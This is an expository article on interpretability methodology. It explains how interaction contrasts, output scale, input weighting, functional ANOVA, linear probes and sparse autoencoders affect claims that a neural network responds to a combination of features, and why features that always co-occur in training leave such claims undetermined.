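# Which counterfactual inputs count when testing a neural network's sensitivity to combinations of features

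## What does it mean for a network to be sensitive to a combination of features?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Engineers fit the parameters to examples instead of writing the function by hand, so nobody knows in advance what the finished network will respond to. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out. Many of their findings have the form "the network responds to X", where X is often a combination of features. For example, a doctor who relied on a chest X-ray classifier would want to know whether it reacts to a shadow on the lung, to a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image, or only to the two together.

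A claim of this kind implies that the output would have been different if the stamp had been missing, so it covers more than the network's behaviour on images it has already processed. Researchers test such claims with counterfactual inputs, which differ from a given input in a chosen respect, or by changing something inside the network and observing the output. The result depends on which changes they try and on what they mean by "sensitive to a combination". The phrase covers at least three claims, and a network can satisfy one while failing the other two.

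### Features, activations and patching

Suppose a classifier receives pictures of single coloured shapes and scores each one for the label "target". "Red" and "square" are features of these pictures, meaning properties of the input that can be present or absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, instead calls such a property a "concept" and defines a feature as a structure inside the network whose activity predicts the concept and has a causal bearing on it. Both uses are common, and for most purposes "red" can mean either the colour on the screen or the internal activity that tracks it.

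Between input and output, a network computes layers of numbers called internal activations. The activations of a layer with 500 units form a point in a 500-dimensional space. Suppose that in one layer of the classifier, redness shifts this point in one direction and squareness shifts it in another.

The natural distribution consists of the inputs that the network receives in training or use, with their frequencies, and the internal states that those inputs produce. These natural states usually fill only a small part of the space of possible states. Mathematicians call such a region a manifold, and a state outside it is off-manifold. If a researcher set the redness direction to twenty times its usual strength and every other number in the layer to zero, the resulting state probably wouldn't correspond to any picture. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural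 networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls internal states "divergent" when an experiment has pushed them away from the natural distribution.

Activation patching is the most common way of changing the inside of a network on purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure, which for the shape classifier runs as follows. The researcher picks two pictures that differ in one respect, say a blue square and a red square, and chooses which activations to replace. She runs the network on the blue square and saves those activations. Then she runs it on the red square, overwrites the chosen activations with the saved ones, and reads the score. If the score falls to what a blue square gets, the patched activations carried whatever made the colour matter. (The transplant can also go the other way, from the red square into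 the blue one, and the two directions can give different answers.)

Patching in activations from another run gives more control over which features change than zeroing activations does. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". Patching from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question the same. To change the language and keep the landmark, one can patch from an Italian version of the original prompt.

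### The four cases and the interaction contrast

Two features that can each be present or absent give four cases: neither (a blue circle), red only (a red circle), square only (a blue square), and both (a red square). We write the network's outputs in these cases as f00, f10, f01 and f11, where the first digit shows whether red is present and the second whether square is. We call the two cases with exactly one feature the mixed cases.

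How much does red matter? Among squares, its effect is f11 - f01. Among circles, it is f10 - f00. If the two effects are equal, the colour does the same work whatever the shape. If they differ, the difference is

f11 - f10 - f01 + f00,

the interaction contrast. Starting from the effect of "square" leads to the same expression, so the contrast belongs to the pair and favours neither feature. It equals zero exactly when the output is a fixed starting level plus a fixed amount for red plus a fixed amount for square.

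| Rule | Neither | Red only | Square only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| XOR (one but not both) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | -2 |

A positive contrast means that the two features together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means they raise it by less. A network needs only a simple operation to move from one row of the table to another. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If its input is red plus square, it adds the two features, but if its input is red plus square minus one, its four outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND.

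The name "interaction contrast" comes from epidemiology. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* defines it for two risk factors of a disease, using the same four terms, and trials that test two treatments at once apply it to patients' response rates. In machine learning, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) base a detector of feature interactions on it in *How does this interaction affect me?* They picture the four cases as the corners of a rectangle, with the output as the height above each corner; the contrast is zero when a flat plane fits through all four points. In activation patching, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression for the interaction between a patched component and the rest of the network.

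The sign of the contrast can differ from the direction of the joint effect. In an example from Tsang and colleagues, "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment classifier's score, yet the contrast for the pair is positive because the two words together lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects. They measure the joint effect with f11 - f00, which leaves out the mixed cases. Their detector squares the contrast to measure its strength, which removes the sign, so the AND and OR rules in the table would both score 1 and XOR would score 4.

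Real inputs also have more than two features, and the contrast for red and square may change with the size of the shape or the background behind it. A thorough check would compute the contrast in every setting of the remaining features, but the number of settings doubles with each added feature. Tsang and colleagues instead average the contrast over two settings, one with the rest of the input unchanged and one with the rest replaced by a neutral baseline. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it relies on the assumption that mixing real and baseline features does not create special interactions.

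### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose a researcher reports that the shape classifier is sensitive to red-and-square.

She may mean *dependence*, where the picture is a red square and the output would change if the combination were absent. Interpretability researchers usually mean this by "causal". Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces it to the philosopher David Lewis, for whom an event E depends on a cause C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. The obvious test is to remove one feature at a time from the red square, making it a blue square or a red circle, and see whether the score changes.

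She may mean *interaction*: the contrast is not zero, so no sum of separate effects reproduces the four outputs.

Or she may mean *selectivity*, where the network responds to red and square together but to neither alone. Neuroscientists have long called a neuron "combination-sensitive" when it is selective for specific combinations of stimulus features. Delay-tuned neurons in bats, which integrate a sonar pulse with its returning echo, are a standard example. *Distinct nonlinear spectrotemporal integration in primary and secondary auditory cortices* gives a sense of how common such cells are: among neurons that did not respond to single tones, 53.0% in the primary area and 55.2% in the secondary area responded to two tones played at once or slightly apart.

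Now consider a classifier that simply adds the two features, scoring 0 when neither is present, 1 when either is present alone, and 2 when both are. Removing either feature from a red square lowers the score from 2 to 1, so there is dependence on both. The contrast is zero, so there is no interaction, and a red circle already scores 1, so there is no selectivity. A researcher who ran only the removals could truthfully report that the network needs both features for its full response, but many readers would wrongly conclude that it detects their conjunction.

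Removing one feature at a time can't distinguish a network that adds features from an AND gate, because the score can drop by the same amount in both. An AND gate's score falls from 1 to 0 when either feature is removed. Knowing the scores themselves in these three cases isn't enough either. For example, if a red square scores 2 and each mixed case scores 1, the network is additive if a blue circle scores 0, but an AND gate with a resting level of 1 if a blue circle scores 1. The mixed cases are also necessary, since f00 and f11 alone are compatible with any interaction contrast. Measuring interaction or selectivity therefore requires all four cases, which is difficult when some of them never occur naturally.

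The claims do not simply differ in strength. Selectivity implies interaction, because when either feature alone gives the same output as neither, the contrast reduces to f11 - f00, which is not zero when the network responds to the pair. But an OR gate interacts without being selective, and it fails the removal test. Removing red from a red square leaves the output at 1 because square is enough. Mueller compares this to two children who throw stones at a bottle at the same moment. Either stone alone would have broken the bottle, so by the one-at-a-time test, neither throw caused it to break.

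XOR does the reverse. Starting from the red square, removing either feature changes the output from 0 to 1, while removing both leaves it at 0. The phrase "if the combination were absent" is therefore ambiguous. The combination is absent if red is missing, if square is missing, or if both are, and for OR and XOR, removing one feature has a different effect from removing both. A claim that a network depends on a combination should specify which absence it means.

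A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour alone. Barez and colleagues apply these terms to components inside a network, but they can also describe input features. The removal test shows that red and square are each necessary for the full score. Selectivity also means that neither is sufficient for any response.

### The contrast depends on the output scale

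So far "the output" has meant a single number, but a classifier produces several values that could count as its output. Just before the end, it computes a logit, a score that can be any real number. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^-x) then turns the logit x into a probability between 0 and 1, and a program may turn that probability into a yes or a no.

Suppose the logit is -4 with neither feature, -1 with either one alone, and 2 with both. Each feature adds 3, whether or not the other is present. The contrast is 2 + 1 + 1 - 4 = 0, so the network is additive on this scale. The other rows describe the same network on the same four pictures.

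| Scale | Neither | Red only | Square only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | -4 | -1 | -1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.881 | +0.36 |
| Logarithm of the probability | -4.018 | -1.313 | -1.313 | -0.127 | -1.52 |
| Decision ("yes" above 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The 0.36 comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is flat at the ends and steep in the middle. Adding three logits raises the probability by about 25 percentage points starting from -4, and by about 61 starting from -1. The same step raises the probability more when the other feature has already moved the network to the steep part of the curve. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the logit started.

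Taking the logarithm of the probability even reverses the sign. The red square's probability is already close to 1 and has little room to rise, so the pair appears to have less effect than its parts combined. In the last row, which matters most for the three claims, the program outputs yes only for red squares, which makes it a perfect AND gate. A plain adder fails the selectivity test on the scale on which it adds, but passes once a cut-off is applied to its output.

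Medical statisticians have long known that whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* lists three measures of interaction between two treatments, based on differences in response rates, ratios of rates and ratios of odds, and these can disagree. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* adds that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. A claim that two features interact therefore means little unless it specifies the scale.

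For networks, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits, or the difference between the logits of two answers. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each component adds its output to a running total from which the network computes its logits. They reason that a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit but not to a probability, though they grant that this does not hold everywhere. Tsang and colleagues also use a logit as the output when there are several classes. Logits seem the better default for a claim about how the network computes its answer, but someone who wants to know which pictures will set off an alarm has good reason to look at the network's decisions instead.

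Changing the output scale cannot create or destroy dependence if larger numbers always map to larger ones, because unequal outputs then stay unequal. A yes-or-no decision does not meet this condition, because it gives all outputs on the same side of the cut-off the same value. The exact AND, OR and XOR patterns also keep the sign of their contrast under such a change, because their equal outputs stay equal. In graded patterns like the one in the table, the sign can depend on the scale, and trained networks rarely produce exactly equal outputs.

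### A published test for composite concepts

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) define combinations of features explicitly. They wanted to know whether networks build complex concepts out of simpler ones, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought minds do. They made synthetic images from three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of stroke, and gave each of the 18 combinations an invented name. A "dax", for example, is oval, horizontal and smooth. Lovering and Pavlick describe this as simple conjunction, in which a composite concept is present when all its constituents are.

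Five image models, three of them pretrained, then went through four tests. One checks whether the model's label follows the right visible properties, another whether a single detector recognises "oval" in classes it was not trained on, and another whether "horizontal" can be erased from the internal activations while "oval" stays readable. The results on these three were largely good. For instance, models trained on unbiased images correctly labelled about 98% of carefully matched pictures.

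The remaining test is whether the constituents cause the model's answer. Lovering and Pavlick erased one kind of constituent, such as layout, from the model's internal representation and then had the classifier predict a name. If the name depends on the constituents, the classifier should get the layout right only at the chance rate of 33% and still get shape and stroke right. All five models failed because they still predicted the erased property at rates far above chance.

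Lovering and Pavlick consider two possible explanations for the failure. The classifier may use a part of the representation that they didn't erase, perhaps one that stands for "oval and horizontal" as a single unit. The erasure may also have been incomplete, since their method removes only information that a linear classifier can read, and they report results after its first step. Further steps damaged the properties they meant to keep.

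In the terms above, this tests for dependence by removing one constituent at a time. An adder could still pass it. Suppose a classifier gives each name one point for each of its constituents that appears in the picture. An intact dax scores 3 for "dax" and at most 2 for any other name, so the classifier names it correctly. If the layout is erased, the names that differ only in layout tie, and the classifier has to guess among them, as the test requires. Yet with the stroke held at smooth, the score for "dax" is 3 when the shape and layout both fit, 2 when only one fits and 1 when neither does, so the contrast is 3 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 0. Telling the adder from a true conjunction would require comparing the scores for "dax" across all four cases. Lovering and Pavlick drew each of their matched scenes in all 18 combinations, so the pictures for that comparison exist.

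## Why does the verdict change with the inputs the researcher tries?

### The modal objection

Philosophers call the claim that a network is sensitive to red-and-square modal, because it concerns what is possible as well as what is actual. Whether it is true depends on which possibilities count, and this is the basis of an objection to testing networks with counterfactual inputs at all.

Suppose we call the shape classifier "sensitive to colour" if a change of colour alters its output for at least one possible picture. The possible pictures include shapes of every size on every background, and also images of random static with a patch of red in one corner. Hardly any trained network would give the same output after every recolouring of every picture, so by this definition nearly every network is sensitive to nearly every feature. The same is true of combinations of features. The output of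 a ReLU network has thousands of bends, so some set of four possible pictures will almost certainly have a nonzero interaction contrast.

If every change of colour has to alter the output instead, a single exception refutes the claim that a network is sensitive, and almost every network has one. Even a perfect AND gate fails, since turning a red circle blue leaves its output at 0.

A useful claim about sensitivity falls between "some change to the input" and "every change", so it applies to changes within a certain range. The network alone doesn't determine that range, because its parameters fix an output for every possible input, including static, without distinguishing the inputs that matter. Claims about "most changes" or "the average change" have the same problem, because they depend on how much each change counts, which the network doesn't determine either.

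Once a researcher has fixed a range of inputs, whether a network is sensitive to a combination of features over that range is a fact about the network rather than a matter of opinion. Similarly, a wine glass is fragile with respect to the knocks it gets in a kitchen and sturdy with respect to a breeze, and both are facts about the glass. Problems arise when two researchers use different ranges without noticing, or when one of them tests a narrow range and reports the result as if it held for all inputs.

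Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position* that a claim about a network's internals should specify the quantity it estimates and the class of interventions it covers. They compare the researcher to someone holding two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, testing whether a network treats sentiment separately from topic requires cases in which one changes and the other stays the same. Their advice leaves open which class of interventions to choose, and philosophers have proposed several rules for that choice.

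### How much of an AND network's output is interaction?

Two researchers who test the same inputs can still get different results if they weight those inputs differently. Suppose a network computes a perfect AND of red and square, with a contrast of 1. To measure how much of the variation in its output comes from interaction, a researcher finds the additive function that best fits the outputs in the four cases and measures the variation it leaves unexplained. She weights each case by w, the share of pictures that fall into it.

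The left-over error has a simple formula. An additive function has a contrast of zero, so subtracting one from the network's output leaves the contrast unchanged. The four errors must therefore satisfy

e11 - e10 - e01 + e00 = C,

where C is the network's own contrast. An error e in a case with weight w costs w·e². The cheapest way to make up the required total is to put the large errors in the rare cases, where they cost least. At the optimum, w·e has the same size in all four cases, since otherwise she could lower the cost by moving a little of the error from one case to another. So each error equals k/w for some constant k, with a plus sign for "both" and "neither" and a minus sign for the mixed cases. The errors have to add up to C, which gives k = C / (sum of 1/w), and the total cost is

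least possible error = C² / (sum of 1/w).

If all four cases are equally common, each weight w is 1/4, the sum of 1/w is 16, and the smallest possible error is 1/16. The variance of the output is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, so interaction accounts for one third of the variance.

If red and square nearly always occur together, so that each mixed case makes up 1% of the pictures and each of the other two cases 49%, the sum of 1/w rises to about 204 and the least error falls to 0.0049. The variance is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25, so the share of interaction is about 2%, even though the network and its contrast of 1 haven't changed.

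| Case | Output of the AND network | Best additive fit, all cases at 25% | Best additive fit, mixed cases at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | -0.25 | -0.01 |
| Red only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Square only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The last column shows that the interaction is concentrated in the mixed cases, where the additive fit is wrong by about half the full range. The fit is almost perfect for the 98% of pictures that have both features or neither. Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. The 2% is a fair summary of the network's ordinary behaviour. But it would badly mislead a doctor whose X-ray classifier was trained on images where the hospital's stamp and the lung shadow appeared together, if the hospital then began to stamp every image.

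Rare mixed cases do not always shrink the interaction share. An XOR network outputs 1 only in the mixed cases, so all of its variance is interaction under both sets of weights. In the AND network, the share falls because attributing half of the jump from 0 to 1 to red and half to square gives the wrong output only in the mixed cases, which are few.

### Functional ANOVA

This calculation is a small instance of functional ANOVA (functional analysis of variance), which splits any function of several features into a constant, a term for each single feature, a term for each pair, and so on for larger groups. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trace its history in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. Hoeffding introduced it in 1948 for features that vary independently, and Stone, Huang and Hooker later extended it to features that depend on one another. In the extended version, the term for a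 pair must be uncorrelated with every function of either feature alone, so it contains only what the single-feature terms cannot express.

When features vary independently, the interaction term for a colour and a shape equals the output minus the average output for that colour and the average output for that shape, plus the overall average. This shortcut gives wrong answers when the features are correlated. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) shows this for a weighted sum of two correlated variables, where the shortcut produces an interaction term although the function is purely additive. The same happens with the classifier that adds red and square, which gives a red square a score of 2. If each mixed case again makes up 1% of the pictures, the average score is 1.98 among red pictures, 1.98 among squares and 1 overall. The shortcut then assigns the red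 square an interaction of 2 - 1.98 - 1.98 + 1 = -0.96, although the network has none. The correct method, which minimises the weighted error, gives zero.

A companion paper, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), solves the problem exactly for any number of features that take a limited set of values. For two present-or-absent features, its interaction term has the same pattern as the errors above, which is plus or minus one divided by the probability of each case.

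The split also removes an ambiguity in describing interactions. One can write AND as "nothing for red, nothing for square, 1 for the pair", or as half a point for each feature with a correction for the pair. Both descriptions produce the same outputs, but each gives red a different effect. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) defines a "pure" interaction as the variance that no smaller set of features can explain, and gives a procedure for extracting it. The procedure starts with a table of values for the pair, subtracts the weighted mean of each row and column, and adds those means to the single-feature effects, repeating until every mean is zero. With equal weights, AND leaves the XOR pattern, with +1/4 in the "both" and "neither" cells and -1/4 in the mixed cells. OR leaves the same numbers with the signs reversed. By this definition,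 AND and OR contain equally strong interactions, and each is an XOR with single-feature effects added.

This can change how we interpret an experiment. An earlier study tested whether random forests, which combine many decision trees, can detect interactions between genes. It simulated several kinds of interaction, including "interaction only" and "synergistic", and its results looked discouraging. When Lengerich and colleagues separated pure interactions from single-feature effects, they found the same amount of pure interaction in every kind except a control with none. But the single-feature effects were three times as large in the "synergistic" data as in the "interaction only" data. The supposed types of interaction therefore differed in their single-feature effects, and the forests found interactions more readily where those effects were strong.

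The procedure needs weights, though, and Lengerich and colleagues write that effects "can only be understood in conjunction with a data distribution". They compared weighting all cases equally, weighting them by their frequency in the data, and using a mixture. In models trained to imitate COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, the strength of the single-feature effects varied considerably with the weighting. An auditor measuring how much the system relies on a feature could therefore reach different conclusions from the same model.

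They regard the true data distribution as the correct weighting. That weighting is sensible for describing what a model does in normal use, but it also gives the 2% in the AND example, so someone who worries about mixed cases needs the contrast as well. Reporting both numbers, with the weights, takes little extra work.

With more than a few features, the possible combinations far outnumber the observed ones. Ferrere and colleagues analysed a mushroom classifier with 22 features, whose values allow about 10^14 combinations. On the 8,124 mushrooms in the dataset, single-feature effects alone reproduced the classifier's output almost perfectly. Those mushrooms cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so the classifier may still combine features on the rest. Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge that when many combinations are missing, several decompositions fit the observed cases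 equally well. Their method selects the one with the simplest terms. That is reasonable for a summary, but the method would also find no interaction in a network that combines features only in the missing cases. The preference for simple terms doesn't hide every interaction, though. In their analysis of a poker-hand classifier, single-feature effects explained just 0.3% of the variance, as expected in a game where a card's value depends on the other cards.

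### A third feature can switch an interaction on or off

The contrast for red and square can also depend on the rest of the picture. Suppose a network outputs 1 for large red squares and 0 for all other shapes. When the shapes are large, the network acts as an AND gate for red and square, so the contrast is 1. When they are small, it outputs 0 in all four cases, so a researcher who tests only small shapes would find no interaction between red and square, and no response to either feature.

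Averaging results from tests in several backgrounds helps here, but it can erase an interaction. For example, a network might output 1 whenever at least two of three features are present: red, square and a dark background.

| Background | Neither | Red only | Square only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Dark | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

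The network acts as an AND gate for red and square on a light background and as an OR gate on a dark one. If both backgrounds are equally common, the averaged outputs are perfectly additive, although the network doesn't add red and square on either background. If 90% of the backgrounds are light and background is unrelated to colour and shape, the average contrast is 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8, and the researcher would report something close to AND.

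Functional ANOVA does detect the interaction. When all eight combinations are equally common, each single feature accounts for a quarter of the variance, the three pairs account for none, and the three-way interaction accounts for the remaining quarter. But researchers often compute only the terms for pairs to save effort, and they would miss it. The number of subsets grows too quickly to check them all (20 features have more than a million), so researchers who claim that two features do not interact should state which backgrounds the claim covers and whether the contrast was zero in each of them or only on average.

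### Probes for XOR in a language model

In these examples the researcher knows where the features are. With a language model, she usually has to find the internal activity that represents a feature, and her dataset can determine what she finds. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a layer's activations by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a cut-off. She fits the weights on labelled examples and leaves the model unchanged ("frozen").

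Suppose feature A moves the activations one unit in one direction, and feature B moves them one unit in another. A probe that adds the two movements gets 0 with neither feature, 1 with either alone, and 2 with both. With a cut-off of 1.5 it detects A AND B, and with a cut-off of 0.5 it detects A OR B. Any model that makes two features linearly readable therefore also makes their AND and OR readable, provided that the activations for each of the four combinations of features stay close together, so a successful AND probe is not evidence that the model computes AND.

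The probe cannot, however, detect XOR, because its total is a sum of separate contributions from A and B. Its interaction contrast is therefore zero, meaning that the totals for "both" and "neither" add up to the same number as the totals for the two mixed cases. To detect XOR, the probe would need both mixed totals above the cut-off and the other two below it, which is impossible if the sums are equal. A linear probe can detect XOR only if the activations also contain a component that is not a sum of separate contributions from A and B.

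In 2024 Marks set out to show that language models don't build such components for arbitrary pairs of features, but found that they do. He gave LLaMA-2-13B true and false statements about the locations of cities, some of them negated with "not", and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. There is no obvious reason for a model to track whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present, yet a linear probe detected this XOR in held-out statements with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. A probe that computes OR would be right in three of the four cases, so only accuracy well above 75% is strong evidence of an XOR component. When Marks shifted the activations so that negated and plain statements had the same average, a linear probe could no longer detect "not" by itself but could still detect the XOR.

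*Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a small network that has to compute the AND of many pairs of inputs, describes the consequence that worried Marks. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for A on examples in which B is always absent. In those examples, A XOR B is the same as A, so she cannot tell from her data which of the two the probe has learned. If it has learned the XOR, it will give the wrong answer whenever B is present.

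A probe will usually learn a mixture of the A and XOR directions. Suppose the A direction varies by 1 unit either way, the XOR direction varies by s units either way, and the probe weights each direction by how much it varies in the training data. When B is absent, the two contributions have the same sign, so the probe's total is ±(1 + s²). When B is present, they have opposite signs, so the total is ±(1 - s²). If s is 1/2, the probe still gets the right answer when B is present, but its margin shrinks from 1.25 to 0.75. If s is 1, the total is always zero when B is present, and the probe does no better than chance.

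Probes often carry over to new data, which suggests that s is usually well below 1. In Marks's experiment, a probe for truth trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" also worked on those beginning with "Bob:", though probes trained on plain statements transferred less well to negated ones. *Compressed Computation* offers an explanation. A probe can read both A and A XOR B from the small network, but the largest weight it needs is 4 for A and about 13 for the XOR. Researchers normally train probes with a penalty on large weights, which favours A. The same explanation is plausible for language models, although a toy network cannot establish it. The penalty only makes a probe less likely to learn the XOR instead of A. The direct remedy is to include examples with and without B, but this is difficult because B could be any feature the model represents.

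### Correlated concepts and a frozen network

With B held constant, the researcher has no mixed cases in which B is present without A. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the mixed cases gradually become rarer. They generated 382,459 sentences from a set of grammar rules and labelled each for four properties, which they call concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They controlled how often positive sentiment and the science domain occurred together by including extra copies of certain sentences.

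Mueller and colleagues used the correlated sentences to train probes and sparse autoencoders on the activations of two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that converts the activations into a long list of features, most of them inactive at any one time, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. It is trained without labels, so the researcher has to find the feature that best matches each concept. They chose these features using the training sentences, then measured how well each one tracked its concept on 1,007 test sentences in which the concepts were not correlated. The correlation came from the researchers' own dataset, not from the language models' training, which raises separate problems.

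Probes did best overall, as one would expect of a method that uses labels. Their match with the concepts stayed level until the correlation reached about 0.5, then declined, and at around 0.9 they lost their lead over the autoencoders. The types of autoencoder differ in how they decide which features are active:

- ReLU autoencoders set negative values to zero. They did no better than the other types.
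- Top-K autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest values. They did well overall but less well on positive sentiment.
- SpADE autoencoders activate features according to how close the activations lie to learned reference points. Like the probes, they were stable up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then got worse.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the differences between the activations of two sentences. They were among the best autoencoders and stayed level even at a correlation of 1.

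The flat curve doesn't mean that researchers can ignore correlation. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, say that SSAEs trained on pairs in which sentiment and topic always change together will not recover either of them separately. The results for moderate correlation are more useful in practice, and fairly reassuring, since a correlation of 0.3 between two concepts in a dataset probably won't spoil a probe. Past 0.5, a researcher could conclude that a model has no clean representation of sentiment when the problem is the correlation in her sentences, because the results in these experiments changed even though the language model's weights did not.

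Mueller and colleagues then tested whether the features they found could control the concepts one at a time. They "steered" the model by setting a concept's best-matching feature to five times its highest value in the training data. They then used probes on the final layer to measure the change in the log-odds, or logit, of every concept. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on all the others, so a score of 1 means the side effects together are as large as the intended effect.

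| Autoencoder | Correlation in its training data | Mean selectivity, Pythia-70M | Mean selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

All the averages are below 1, and a score of 0.29 means the side effects total more than three times the intended effect. The scores sum over seven or more values of other concepts, so each side effect can be much smaller than the total. Raising the correlation lowered selectivity in some rows and raised it in others, so correlated training data doesn't explain the problem. Mueller and colleagues did not see the problem when they only observed the features. Most features tracked a single concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features.

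The side effects do not seem to come from features interacting with one another. Mueller and colleagues steered two features in the same run and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects, which tests whether the interaction contrast is zero on the log-odds scale. The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.98 and 1.00. A feature for positive sentiment can therefore change how scientific the model rates a sentence, by nearly the same amount whether or not someone is also steering the science feature. In this respect the features behave like the classifier that adds red and square.

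The range of inputs also limits this finding. The sentences come from a narrow grammar with four concepts, and the reported R² values cover only two of them, science and positive sentiment. The steering strengths ran from 0.1 to 5 times a feature's highest value, so the strongest settings probably account for most of the variance. An interaction that appeared only under weak steering would therefore hardly lower the R².

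## What can be found out when two features always occurred together in training?

Suppose the shape classifier was trained only on blue circles, labeled 0, and red squares, labeled 1, and the trained network labels all of them correctly. We can't determine from its accuracy on these examples whether it responds to red, to square, or to the combination, because red and square always occurred together.

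If the network can only output 0 or 1, there are exactly four ways to fill in the mixed cases:

| Rule | Neither | Red only | Square only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| Red alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Square alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every rule in the table fits the training data perfectly, and would still fit if we added a million more blue circles and red squares. The data do exclude some rules, such as XOR, which would give a red square 0, but infinitely many remain if the output can take any value. If a red circle scores p and a blue square scores q, the contrast is 1 - p - q, and the training data don't limit either number. The contrast is zero for "red alone", for "square alone", and for a network that gives half a point for each feature, so a researcher who manages to measure p and q should report both as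 well as the contrast.

Real features seldom coincide perfectly, but a few exceptions may not help much. Suppose the correct rule is AND and each mixed case makes up 0.1% of the data, or about ten red circles and ten blue squares in 10,000 examples. A network that uses only colour gets just the red circles wrong and scores 99.9%. One that computes OR gets both mixed cases wrong and scores 99.8%, so overall accuracy barely separates either network from one that follows the correct rule.

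The engineer could look at the mixed cases separately, but ten is a small sample. If the network correctly answers "no" to ten new red circles, its true error rate on red circles could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence, because 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Success on the twenty mixed cases in the training set is even weaker evidence, since a large network can memorise twenty exceptions and follow a different rule everywhere else.

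### Building the missing cases

The obvious remedy is to separate the two features at test time. The researcher trains the network on the ambiguous data, freezes it, and tests it on red circles and blue squares. If the network outputs "yes" for red circles and "no" for blue squares, it is using colour. If it outputs "no" for both, it is computing AND. Because the network never trains on the new pictures, the test doesn't change the rule it learned.

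Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran this test on drawings that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation, with three values of each. In the training pictures all four properties changed together, so any one of them was enough to predict the label. This left 78 of the 81 possible combinations for the test. Suppose small shapes always had label 1 in training, triangles label 2 and blue shapes label 3. The label the network gives a small blue triangle then shows which property it relies on.

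They trained three types of network, ten times each, and scored each network on the full set of combinations four times, as if the right answer were determined by colour, shape, scale or orientation in turn. A network that follows colour perfectly scores 100% for colour and 33% for each other property, because each of those properties agrees with colour in a third of the combinations. All three types scored close to 100% for colour. Two scored 33% for everything else, while the third also responded somewhat to scale, shape and orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied on scale instead.

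Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to simplicity. They looked for the smallest network that could memorise the labels for each property. It needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. They argue that simple rules correspond to more of the possible parameter settings, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

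Networks can also follow orientation and still fit the ambiguous data. Scimeca and colleagues produced such networks by training on all the combinations with orientation as the label. They then found a continuous path of parameter settings from a colour-following network to an orientation-following one, along which the error on the ambiguous data stays near zero. The network switches from one rule to the other somewhere along this path, but the switch can't be detected from its performance on the training data.

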